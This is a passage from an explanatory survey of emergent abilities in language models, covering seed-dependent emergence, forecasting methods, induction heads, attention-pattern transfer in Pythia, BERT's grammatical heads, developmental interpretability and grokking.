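The most common score rises from 10 to 90 per cent between sizes 3 and 4, even though the odds change no more sharply there than between other sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each of those two sizes has a 36 per cent chance of seeing the jump (0.6 × 0.6) and a 16 per cent chance of seeing the larger model do worse (0.4 × 0.4).

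Something like this second result happened in the counting task. As Zhao and colleagues made the networks wider, the average score fell and then rose. The models that succeeded kept getting better throughout, but the average dipped because a smaller share of models succeeded.

### Whether the two clusters are real

All-or-nothing scoring could have produced the clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure. For each addition problem, they took the highest loss on any token, then averaged these values over the problems. Averaging over all the tokens would have hidden failures, because even a wrong answer has mostly correct digits. The models still fell into two clusters on this measure.

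They then turned to larger language models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They randomized the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer instead of training each model from scratch, then continued training on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU. They say they did this 80 times for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger of the two models.

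When practice questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, scored close to zero. They had not learned to reply with one of the permitted options. At 10 per cent, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored 25 per cent or above. With more than 20 per cent, all the copies scored around 25 per cent or higher. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently scored that high when practice questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture.

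The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on the right answers. According to a statistical test, a single cluster would look this divided by chance less than one time in a thousand. In some cases, clusters were visible in the loss but not in the accuracy. The training loss, however, formed one smooth hump.

In the Qwen result, the clusters differ mainly in whether a model has learned to answer in the right format. The "successful" cluster begins at 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing on MMLU, and none of this training fully restored the original models' knowledge. The copies also shared most of their starting weights, so they are only a substitute for independent runs.

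The finding about format still matters to the history of emergence because 51 of Wei's 137 abilities are MMLU subjects. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the jump in MMLU scores to learning the multiple-choice format. If that is right, learning the format could make a model seem to acquire virology, law and formal logic at about the same size. The jump would be real, but a list of subjects would poorly describe what the model had learned.

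In a third experiment, which is closer to a real choice between skills, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main one. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" With three layers, most models scored around 70 per cent on sentences like this and followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned to move the first auxiliary, which is the wrong rule for English.

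*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for such effects in Pythia models, with ten seeds at each size. It linked sudden gains during training to models learning particular attention patterns.

### What each side gets right

Those who believe in emergence are right that some skills need a minimum capacity, and that a model may either have a skill or lack it, with little in between. But the size at which one model first succeeded is not necessarily the size the skill requires. A skill that emerged at 13 billion parameters in one series of models might not emerge at that size if the same series were trained with different random seeds.

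Schaeffer and colleagues are right that many published jumps come from how models are scored, and that a gradual change often underlies a sudden result. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the gradual change is in the chance that a model learns the skill, which no method of scoring a single model can reveal. This evidence comes from small models and a few tasks, so it is unknown how many of the 137 abilities depend on luck in training.

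### Whether such abilities can be forecast

Wei and his co-authors thought that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. The loss itself is predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula for it:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from small training runs. The number *e* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became.

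A common way to forecast a model's test score is to predict its loss and then estimate the score from the loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 31 models and 12 tests in which loss and score had a correlation of about −0.95. But a strong correlation among existing models may not reveal a jump that none of them has reached. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a version of this method that fits the relationship between loss and score only to models that already have the ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* notes that forecasting test scores is still difficult even with carefully chosen measures.

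A newer approach is to make the test easier until small models can do some of it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) gives models hints of varying strength and measures how accuracy depends on the hints and the computing power used in training. Two small models might both score zero unaided but 20 and 35 per cent with a strong hint, and researchers can extrapolate from that difference. To forecast a large model's score, the researchers put its computing power into the fitted formula and set the hint strength to zero. They report accurate forecasts even when all the small models had scored zero on the original test. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning in a similar way in 2024, since a little practice on a task can make an ability appear in smaller models.

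This undermines the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable by nature, at least for tests chosen in advance. It helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues point out that developers may not know a model has some ability until a user happens to ask for it. Training after the base model also adds uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this training can change scores a great deal even when the computing power used for pre-training stays the same. If success depends partly on the random seed, a forecast for one expensive run should give the odds of success as well as a likely score.

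Researchers can also forecast abilities during a single training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers of the same size, differing only in their seeds, and tried to predict when each would learn induction (continuing a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text). Howe watched for an attention head that looks back at the previous token, which is known to be a step towards induction. The order in which the models formed this head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). This signal typically appeared 975 steps before induction, or about 15 per cent of the training.

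Howe then tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself, the head gave a false alarm in all ten runs that had been prevented from learning the full ability. A stricter rule based on more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method has so far worked only in small models, and only for abilities whose mechanism researchers already know something about.

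## Tracing a sudden ability to what the model learned

Howe could forecast when small models would learn to continue a repeated pattern because researchers already knew which attention heads the skill needs. Nobody knows this for most abilities, and researchers usually try to find out by examining a finished model. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, thinks this often goes wrong. In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, she uses the title phrase to describe attempts to explain a trained model without looking at how it developed.

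Saphra thinks researchers tell pleasing but possibly wrong stories about the structures they find in finished networks. A structure may be left over from early training, as the human tailbone is from evolution, or it may be a side effect that was never useful. Europeans told a similar story for centuries, that a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick was honoured to have the guest. It is hard to see that the bird is being tricked without asking how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved.

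Her favourite example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, penalised this selectivity during training. One network's accuracy on new images rose by more than 2 per cent, and another stayed just as accurate when its selectivity was cut to two-fifths of the usual level.

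In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked how such neurons develop in a larger image network. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then mostly faded over the next few. Disabling the selective neurons also did more harm in that early period than later. The ones in the finished network are therefore largely left over from a brief early phase of training, except in the last layers, where they stay important.

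These neurons seem to help at the beginning of training, but even then they are not indispensable. When Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty to suppress them from the start, accuracy suffered throughout training, but the same penalty made little difference if it began after the first pass. Networks slowly caught up if the penalty was removed after a few passes. Saphra's claim in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that networks perform better if researchers prevent these neurons from developing is therefore only partly right.

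Saphra concedes that some claims about a model can be established without knowing how it developed. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution, and studying a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property of the text. She also accepts that watching a model train cannot establish a cause without an experiment.

### The grammar-tracking heads of BERT

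In *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, Saphra sorts evidence by whether it comes from finished models or from their development, and by whether it is an observation, a correlation across many models or the result of an experiment.

The prinia of the title is an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each female. The markings help her tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests, though European scientists had assumed they were camouflage. Some of the evidence is a correlation, in that the species such parasites favour have more distinctive eggs. Egg patterns are also more elaborate on continents where parasites have a longer history, and Saphra treats the continents as if they were checkpoints from different moments in evolution. The best evidence is a natural experiment in which birds that spread to islands without parasites gradually lost their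 egg markings.

Her main example from AI is BERT, a language model that learns to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "builds" to its subject, "bird", and another might link it to its object, "nests". It is natural to suppose that BERT handles grammar well because of these heads. The evidence looks like this:

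| | Finished models | Models during training |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | BERT has the heads and is good at grammar | The heads form just before grammar improves |
| Correlation | None across 25 models | Not reported |
| Experiment | Removing such heads does more damage than removing others | Suppressing the heads lowers the grammar score |

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) report most of these results in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They first compared 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Models whose attention followed grammar more closely were no better at grammar or at filling in blanks. This is some evidence that the attention heads that follow grammar don't matter, but if all the seeds produced about the same amount of this structure, the comparison could not show what a model would be like without it.

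The team then trained three new models and tracked them during training. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model should assign the correct sentence a higher probability. About 20,000 steps into training, the heads' attention to grammatical neighbours rose abruptly and the loss began to fall steeply. The grammar score jumped soon afterwards. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with continuous measures, so they were not the kind of illusion that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

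One thing can precede another without causing it, so the team also changed the loss that training minimises:

*L* = *L*(blanks) + λ · Σ γ

Here *L*(blanks) is the ordinary loss, and γ measures the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words, added up over all such pairs. A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

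| Grammatical attention | Loss on blanks | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure removed the jump in grammar and left a lower score. Promoting it made both jumps come earlier but did not raise the final score, and it made the model much worse at filling in blanks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is a little too strong, because guessing would score 50 per cent on BLiMP, and the suppressed models lost 7 of the 24 points by which ordinary models beat chance. They evidently had another way to get most of the pairs right.

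The suppressed models seem to have relied more on distant words and less on grammatical neighbours. The two strategies apparently compete, which may be why brief suppression slightly improved the model. This advantage faded with longer training. If the suppression went on too long, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never happened. The researchers acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something closely tied to the heads rather than the heads themselves.

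Suppressing a head from the start of training still provides better evidence than an experiment on a finished model could, because it lets the network develop without the head. Removing a head from a finished network may do damage only because other parts have adapted to its presence, even if the network no longer needs what the head once did.

### Induction heads

The best-known case of a sudden ability with a known mechanism is copying. Suppose that a model has read "K 7 M 2 K" and has to predict what comes next. If the pattern repeats, the answer is 7. A pair of attention heads in different layers can find it:

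1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer looks back one token and records what it was. The model's representation of "7" now includes the information that "K" came before it.
2. At the final "K", a head in a later layer searches for a token that came after an earlier "K", and finds the "7".
3. The later head then makes "7" more probable as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens appear, so it works on random strings the model has never seen.

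Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models at Anthropic. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict the next token. The researchers measured this by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a passage from the loss on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the typical probability of the right token at the 500th position went from at most 1.2 times that at the 50th to about 1.5 times.

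One-layer models never improved in this way, as we would expect if the ability requires two heads in sequence. To test this, the team changed the architecture so that a single head could match a token by what came before it, without using an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small models built only from attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the ability.

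Olsson's team proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but said that its evidence for large models was only correlational. Later work has mostly gone against the proposal. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) point out that "in-context learning" can refer to either the fall in loss as a passage goes on, which Olsson's team measured, or learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is the more common meaning.

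"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" reports experiments that disabled attention heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Learning from examples in the prompt depended mainly on "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these heads also act as induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. When the researchers left these overlapping heads on, disabling the other induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did little more harm than disabling heads at random.

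Many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, but none became induction heads later. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. This relationship would be hard to guess from the finished model alone.

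Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether the simpler mechanism has to come first. They trained a model with a billion parameters in the usual way, and another without feedback on any token it could have predicted by copying, which was nearly a third of the text. The second model's accuracy at repeating random strings ended 66 per cent lower, and the sudden improvement disappeared. To check whether less feedback alone could explain this, they briefly trained a third model without feedback on the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps it copied correctly 93.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the ordinary model, compared with 13.3 per cent for the second model.

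That model could still learn from examples when it could not copy the answer from them. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, a model has to supply "Cairo". Across 34 tasks of this kind, it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1 per cent, against 15.1 for the ordinary model. It also learned these tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model.

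So this kind of learning doesn't require a burst of induction heads. The deprived model still formed some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn this way without any. But it does show that two changes can happen at the same time in dozens of models and still be less closely connected than the timing suggests.

### The same ability in fifty Pythia models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues, June 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability appears. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

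In the main task, the model sees a string of numbers followed by the same string with its last number missing. The researchers counted the ability as present if the right number was the model's most probable next token at the end of training. They then searched the saved checkpoints for the first one where this was true and called it the point of emergence.

Some of the smaller models never learned the task, depending on the random seed. All 20 models of the two largest sizes learned it, but at widely different steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't have caused this jump, because probability is continuous.

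To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. An attention head computes how much to draw on each earlier token (its attention pattern, *S*) and what information to take from each one (*V*). Its output is *SV*. The researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded a head's pattern, *S*′. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint with that head's output changed to *S*′*V*, so the head used the later checkpoint's attention pattern while the model kept its own weights.

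They did this for one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much the right answer gained, and then transferred the patterns of up to 16 of the top-ranked heads together. This recovered most of the jump. According to a companion post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), two heads were nearly enough in the copying example. One had learned to attend to the previous token and the other to the token the model should copy, much as in the account of induction heads.

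The same method worked on three other tasks: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about Mary and John. In the last task, one head divided its attention between the two names before the jump and attended mostly to Mary, the right answer, afterwards.

The result is limited because the earlier checkpoint was usually only 1,000 steps behind, in a run of 143,000, so the rest of what the task needs may also have been fairly new. The researchers also tested single prompts, and many of the heads that mattered for one prompt did not matter for another. When they compared different copying prompts in the largest models, the sets of 16 most important heads overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

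### Supplying the pattern during training

Transferring a pattern changes what a saved model does but not how it learns. To study learning, the team trained small transformers on an artificial task with a known solution. Each example is a row of 16 random bits followed by a second row of 16. Each bit in the second row is 1 if an odd number of three particular bits in the first row are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has to learn which three bits determine each bit in the second row.

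The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell sharply. Each drop came when the model mastered one more bit of the second row. At one of these drops, two attention heads switched from spreading their attention nearly evenly to focusing on the three correct bits. The researchers repeated the training with a bonus added to the attention scores for the correct bits. The plateaus vanished, and the model learned the task almost at once. In a harder version, where each answer depended on eight bits, the model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, while the model with it learned the task in under 1,000.

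"Because the ability emerged" is an empty label when given as the reason a Pythia model can complete the string at one checkpoint when it couldn't at the checkpoint before. It fails all three tests because it would be just as true if the ability had appeared at any other step, it identifies nothing that anyone could change, and it predicts nothing beyond the fact it is supposed to explain.

The explanation "because the model learned these attention patterns" passes the test. The earlier checkpoint lacked the patterns and the later one had them. Transferring them changes the answer, which it might not have done. The explanation could still be circular, because the researchers picked out the heads by their effect on the answer. If "these patterns" meant only "whatever makes the model copy", the explanation would be no better than the dormitive virtue. But anyone can see that a head attends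 to the previous token without knowing whether the model gets the answer right.

### Why the patterns are hard to learn

This explanation leaves open why a model that lacks only the right pattern needs tens of thousands of steps to find it, and why some models never do.

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* suggests that learning a pattern resembles searching through possible sets of bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. In the experiments, patterns that covered about half the row were indeed the hardest. With 32 bits, the models failed at nearly every pattern except those that covered one bit or all of them.

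Gradient descent follows small changes that reduce the loss rather than trying out patterns one by one, and in this task there are hardly any such changes. Knowing two of the three relevant bits is no better than tossing a coin for predicting the answer, so a pattern that is two-thirds right doesn't reduce the loss. In ordinary text, a partly correct pattern usually does help, so the artificial task may exaggerate the difficulty. Gopalani and Hu's *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also identifies slow learning of attention patterns as a main cause of plateaus, and reports that models often reach a partial solution while the loss is still flat.

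The search idea may also explain why larger models learn sooner. They have more heads, and each is another chance to find the right pattern. When Baherwani and colleagues held the total width of a small model fixed and divided it among 128 tiny heads, the model learned the bit task quickly. But heads that small slowed learning on a second task, where the model also had to work out which rule applied, so more heads help only if each is large enough for the task.

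The data matter too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads were weaker when the text contained fewer repeated pairs of tokens, and did not form at all when passages were only 16 tokens long. They also found a formula for the number of training tokens *N* at which the heads appear:

*N* = 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

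*B* is the number of passages the model processes at each step, and *C* is their length in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that the heads will form after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With 512 passages of the same length, it predicts about 407 million tokens but fewer than 800 steps. Predictions and results had a correlation of 0.986. These two settings are enough to estimate, before training starts, when the heads will form, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their appearance is inherently unpredictable.

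Theoretical work has begun to explain such timings, but its findings don't fully agree with results from natural text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified transformer, the time needed for the heads to emerge grows with the square of the passage length. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen, 2025) likewise finds that shorter sequences and more repetition speed up learning. In natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found that longer passages made the heads appear after fewer steps, which they attributed to the model seeing more tokens at each step. More repetition made the heads strengthen faster but had no significant effect on when they appeared.

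### Whether the findings hold for larger models

The Pythia models in Baherwani's study all have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are simple. The researchers leave open whether harder abilities in larger models depend on attention patterns in the same way. One reason for doubt is that a model can easily copy a number once it attends to the right place, but after attending to the right line of a proof, it still has to work out what follows.

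The formula for when induction heads form holds for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size makes no significant difference to it. But the heads' importance for learning from examples did vary with size in the models Yin and Steinhardt tested. They were about as important as function vector heads in the smallest model, but hardly mattered in the larger ones. Studying only the smallest model would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the rest.

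The formula also seems to conflict with Baherwani's finding that larger models learn earlier, but the two studies measured different things. An induction head may form at the same time in a small model and a large one, and the large one may still be quicker to combine it with whatever else a prompt requires. Nobody has tested this directly.

Baherwani's team compared ten seeds, which would cost too much with the largest models. But transferring attention patterns requires only two neighbouring checkpoints from a single run, so a developer that has kept its checkpoints could try it on a much larger model without training anything new.

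## Developmental interpretability and the idea of stages

The researchers who traced induction heads and attention patterns started with an ability they had already chosen. Developmental interpretability is the study of how structures inside a model form and change during training. Its researchers try to find the important moments of a training run without choosing an ability first. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues set out the programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), a LessWrong post. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares developmental interpretability to embryology and the study of finished models to anatomy.

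The post's central conjecture is that most sudden changes seen during training are phase transitions in an exact mathematical sense, in which a learner moves abruptly from one kind of solution to another. If enough of a model's structure forms this way, researchers could understand a finished network one transition at a time, and developers might notice a dangerous ability as it forms. Hoogland and colleagues also listed ways the programme could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually, or transitions might be too frequent to pick out anything in particular. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might never fit together into an account of the whole model.

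### Measuring the shape of the loss

We can picture the loss as a landscape in which every setting of the weights is a place and the loss is its height. A trained model sits near the bottom of a valley. Suppose we may change its weights as long as the loss rises by no more than a small amount ε. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, describes how the volume of permitted settings shrinks as ε gets smaller:

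volume ≈ *c* · ε^λ

Here *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Two models with a single weight *w* show how it works:

- If the loss is *w*², it stays within ε as long as *w* is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The width of that range is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.
- If the loss is *w*⁴, the range runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

With ε at 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second valley has a flatter bottom and leaves ten times as much room.

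A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If a model has *d* weights and each affects the loss as in the first example, λ is *d*/2. Neural networks usually have a much lower λ, because changes to different weights can cancel out. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss of (*u* + *v*)². Raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights. Roughly speaking, λ measures how complex a solution is by counting the directions in which moving the weights raises the loss.

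Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead repeatedly change the weights at random, keeping them near their trained values and favouring low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The more it rises, the higher their estimate of λ.

### Why one solution might suddenly replace another

The theory's main result concerns an ideal Bayesian learner. Such a learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It spreads its belief over all possible sets and revises it as examples come in. Watanabe proved that its belief in the region around a solution depends mainly on

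*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the solution's average loss and the logarithm is natural. The learner favours the region with the lowest *F*, so it trades accuracy against complexity.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 5 higher. Its lower loss saves 0.01 × *n*, and its complexity costs 5 × log *n*. Ignoring smaller terms in the formula, this gives:

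| Examples | Saving | Cost | Solution the learner favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | The simpler one, by about 45 billion to 1 |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | The simpler one, by about 4 to 1 |
| 4,200 | 42.0 | 41.7 | Nearly even |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | The more complex one, by about 1,700 to 1 |

The learner favors the more complex solution above about 4,200 examples. The number of examples grows steadily, but most of the learner's belief shifts from one solution to the other within a fairly narrow range. For a Bayesian learner, this explains why a change is sudden and what would make it happen at a different number of examples, such as a larger difference in loss between the two solutions.

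Gradient descent instead moves a single set of weights downhill, and the *n* in the formula counts examples, not training steps. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that one training run resembles a single particle, and that physics has no phase transitions of a single particle. They argue that the two kinds of transition must still be related because the same landscape shapes both. In a review beneath their post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy praised the programme but called this link one of the theory's two missing pieces. She suggested extending the theory to a practical method, because ideal Bayesian inference needs far too much computation for any real learner. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the correspondence as "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

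A 2023 study of very small networks provides some evidence for this. It found that Bayesian learning and gradient descent both switched rapidly between solutions, and that the estimated λ changed when they did. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the resulting method of deriving predictions from the idealised learner and then testing them on real networks. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the derivation itself as evidence about gradient descent.

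### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the idea to a language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ at checkpoints throughout training and drew a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
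|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that look back at the previous token strengthened |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model became better at using earlier text |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

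They also trained a model with about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and guess zero, which is the best guess without them. By step 40,000, it was using the examples well. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while many weights in one component fell to zero.

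Impressively, a single measure, computed without reference to induction heads, put boundaries near the points where they formed. Other random seeds gave similar divisions. But the researchers looked for matching changes after they drew the boundaries, and they found none for the last stage of each model. In some stages λ fell, whereas λ rises in the theory's standard switch. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of those stages an open problem. They also leave it to future work to show that changes in the landscape cause changes in the model, despite the word "drives" in the title. The paper has also appeared with "and" in place of "drives", which fits the evidence better.

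### Features and circuits in larger models

Other researchers have tracked a model's features, which are directions in its internal activity that stand for something recognisable, such as a word or topic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes studies from 2025 and 2026 that followed features across pre-training checkpoints. Features for single tokens and surface patterns formed first, and abstract or cross-language features formed later. One of the 2025 studies found that features begin as noise and become coherent, but their directions keep drifting before they settle. This drift makes stages harder to study, because a probe that finds a feature at one checkpoint may miss it at the next.

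The order of learning seems to follow a more general rule that networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) found the same order in an artificial language whose statistics the researchers controlled completely. Early in training, the model used only neighbouring tokens and its first few layers, and it learned deeper structure later. Biderman and colleagues mention the stranger case of OpenFold, a model that predicts protein shapes and seems to learn one spatial dimension after another. They don't know which existing theory of simplicity, if any, would have predicted this.

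In November 2026, Ji and colleagues used checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model to test the geometric approach on a mechanism they had already identified. By disabling parts of the network, they had found 26 components that account for most of the model's ability to close nested brackets in the right order. They then measured how steeply the loss rises when the weights of each component change.

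Changes in this steepness correlated with changes in the damage caused by disabling the component (median 0.51). But the correlation was almost as high (0.50) when the researchers compared each component's steepness with the damage for a typical component, so most of the agreement reflected a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more informative about individual components, but it barely tracked the growing importance of those in the bracket circuit (0.09). At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked components in much the same order as the damage from disabling them (0.64), but the agreement fell to 0.16 for brackets in ordinary text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit.

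They also found a problem with the usual method of estimating λ. In this model, the random wandering moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the valley around the trained weights.

### Steering development through the data

Wang and Murfet tried to control which structures form. They measured how the geometry around parts of a network responds when a piece of training data counts for slightly more. If *h* describes the mix of data and μ the measurements of the network, small changes are related by

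*d*μ = χ · *dh*

where χ is the table of measured responses. Solving the equation for *dh* gives the change in the data that should produce a desired change in the network.

Wang and Murfet first used this method on the same small language model that had shown five stages. The method picked out tokens that continue a repeated pattern. When those tokens had zero weight in training, induction heads almost never formed. At four times the usual weight, the heads formed sooner, and there were often three of them instead of one or two. The result resembles that of an experiment by Şahin and colleagues, who withheld feedback on tokens that a model could predict by copying, but Wang and Murfet found the tokens by measuring the network's responses.

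Wang and Murfet's second test is harder to explain without the theory. Small models learned to say whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, from data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule checks the nesting, and the other only checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. They trained 100 models on each of three versions of the data, then tested them on strings for which the rules give different answers. With the original data, the models got 31 per cent of these strings right on average, and most had learned the counting rule. When strings that were correctly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end were added to the data, all 100 models learned the counting rule. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets instead raised the average to 50 per cent.

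Both shifts in behaviour went in the predicted direction. In the first case, λ rose for the nesting solution and stayed about the same for the counting one, as the theory required. In the second, the new strings should have made the counting solution more complex, but they lowered λ for both solutions, and more for nesting, so the prediction about the mechanism was wrong. The method still passes the intervention test, which the earlier work on stages did not.

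### Grokking

Grokking is a striking case of a sudden change during training. A network learns its training examples almost perfectly, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to handle those too. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail what happens in one such network.

Their task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Accuracy on those sums soon reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the other sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

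The finished network treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. Its score for each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is roughly a weighted total of five waves:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Every wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but one wave would not be enough to single that answer out. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. With *k* = 35, that wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the waves together rules it out. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

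Knowing the finished method, they could go back and measure how much of it the network was using at each point. They removed the five frequencies and checked the loss on the training sums, which should hardly change if the network has only memorised them. They also kept nothing but the five frequencies and checked how well the network did with those alone. The measurements divided training into three phases:

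- *Memorisation* (up to pass 1,400): the network learned the training sums without using the five frequencies.
- *Circuit formation* (1,400 to 9,400): it gradually came to rely on rotation, while its loss on new sums stayed high.
- *Cleanup* (9,400 to 14,000): it lost the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums shot up.

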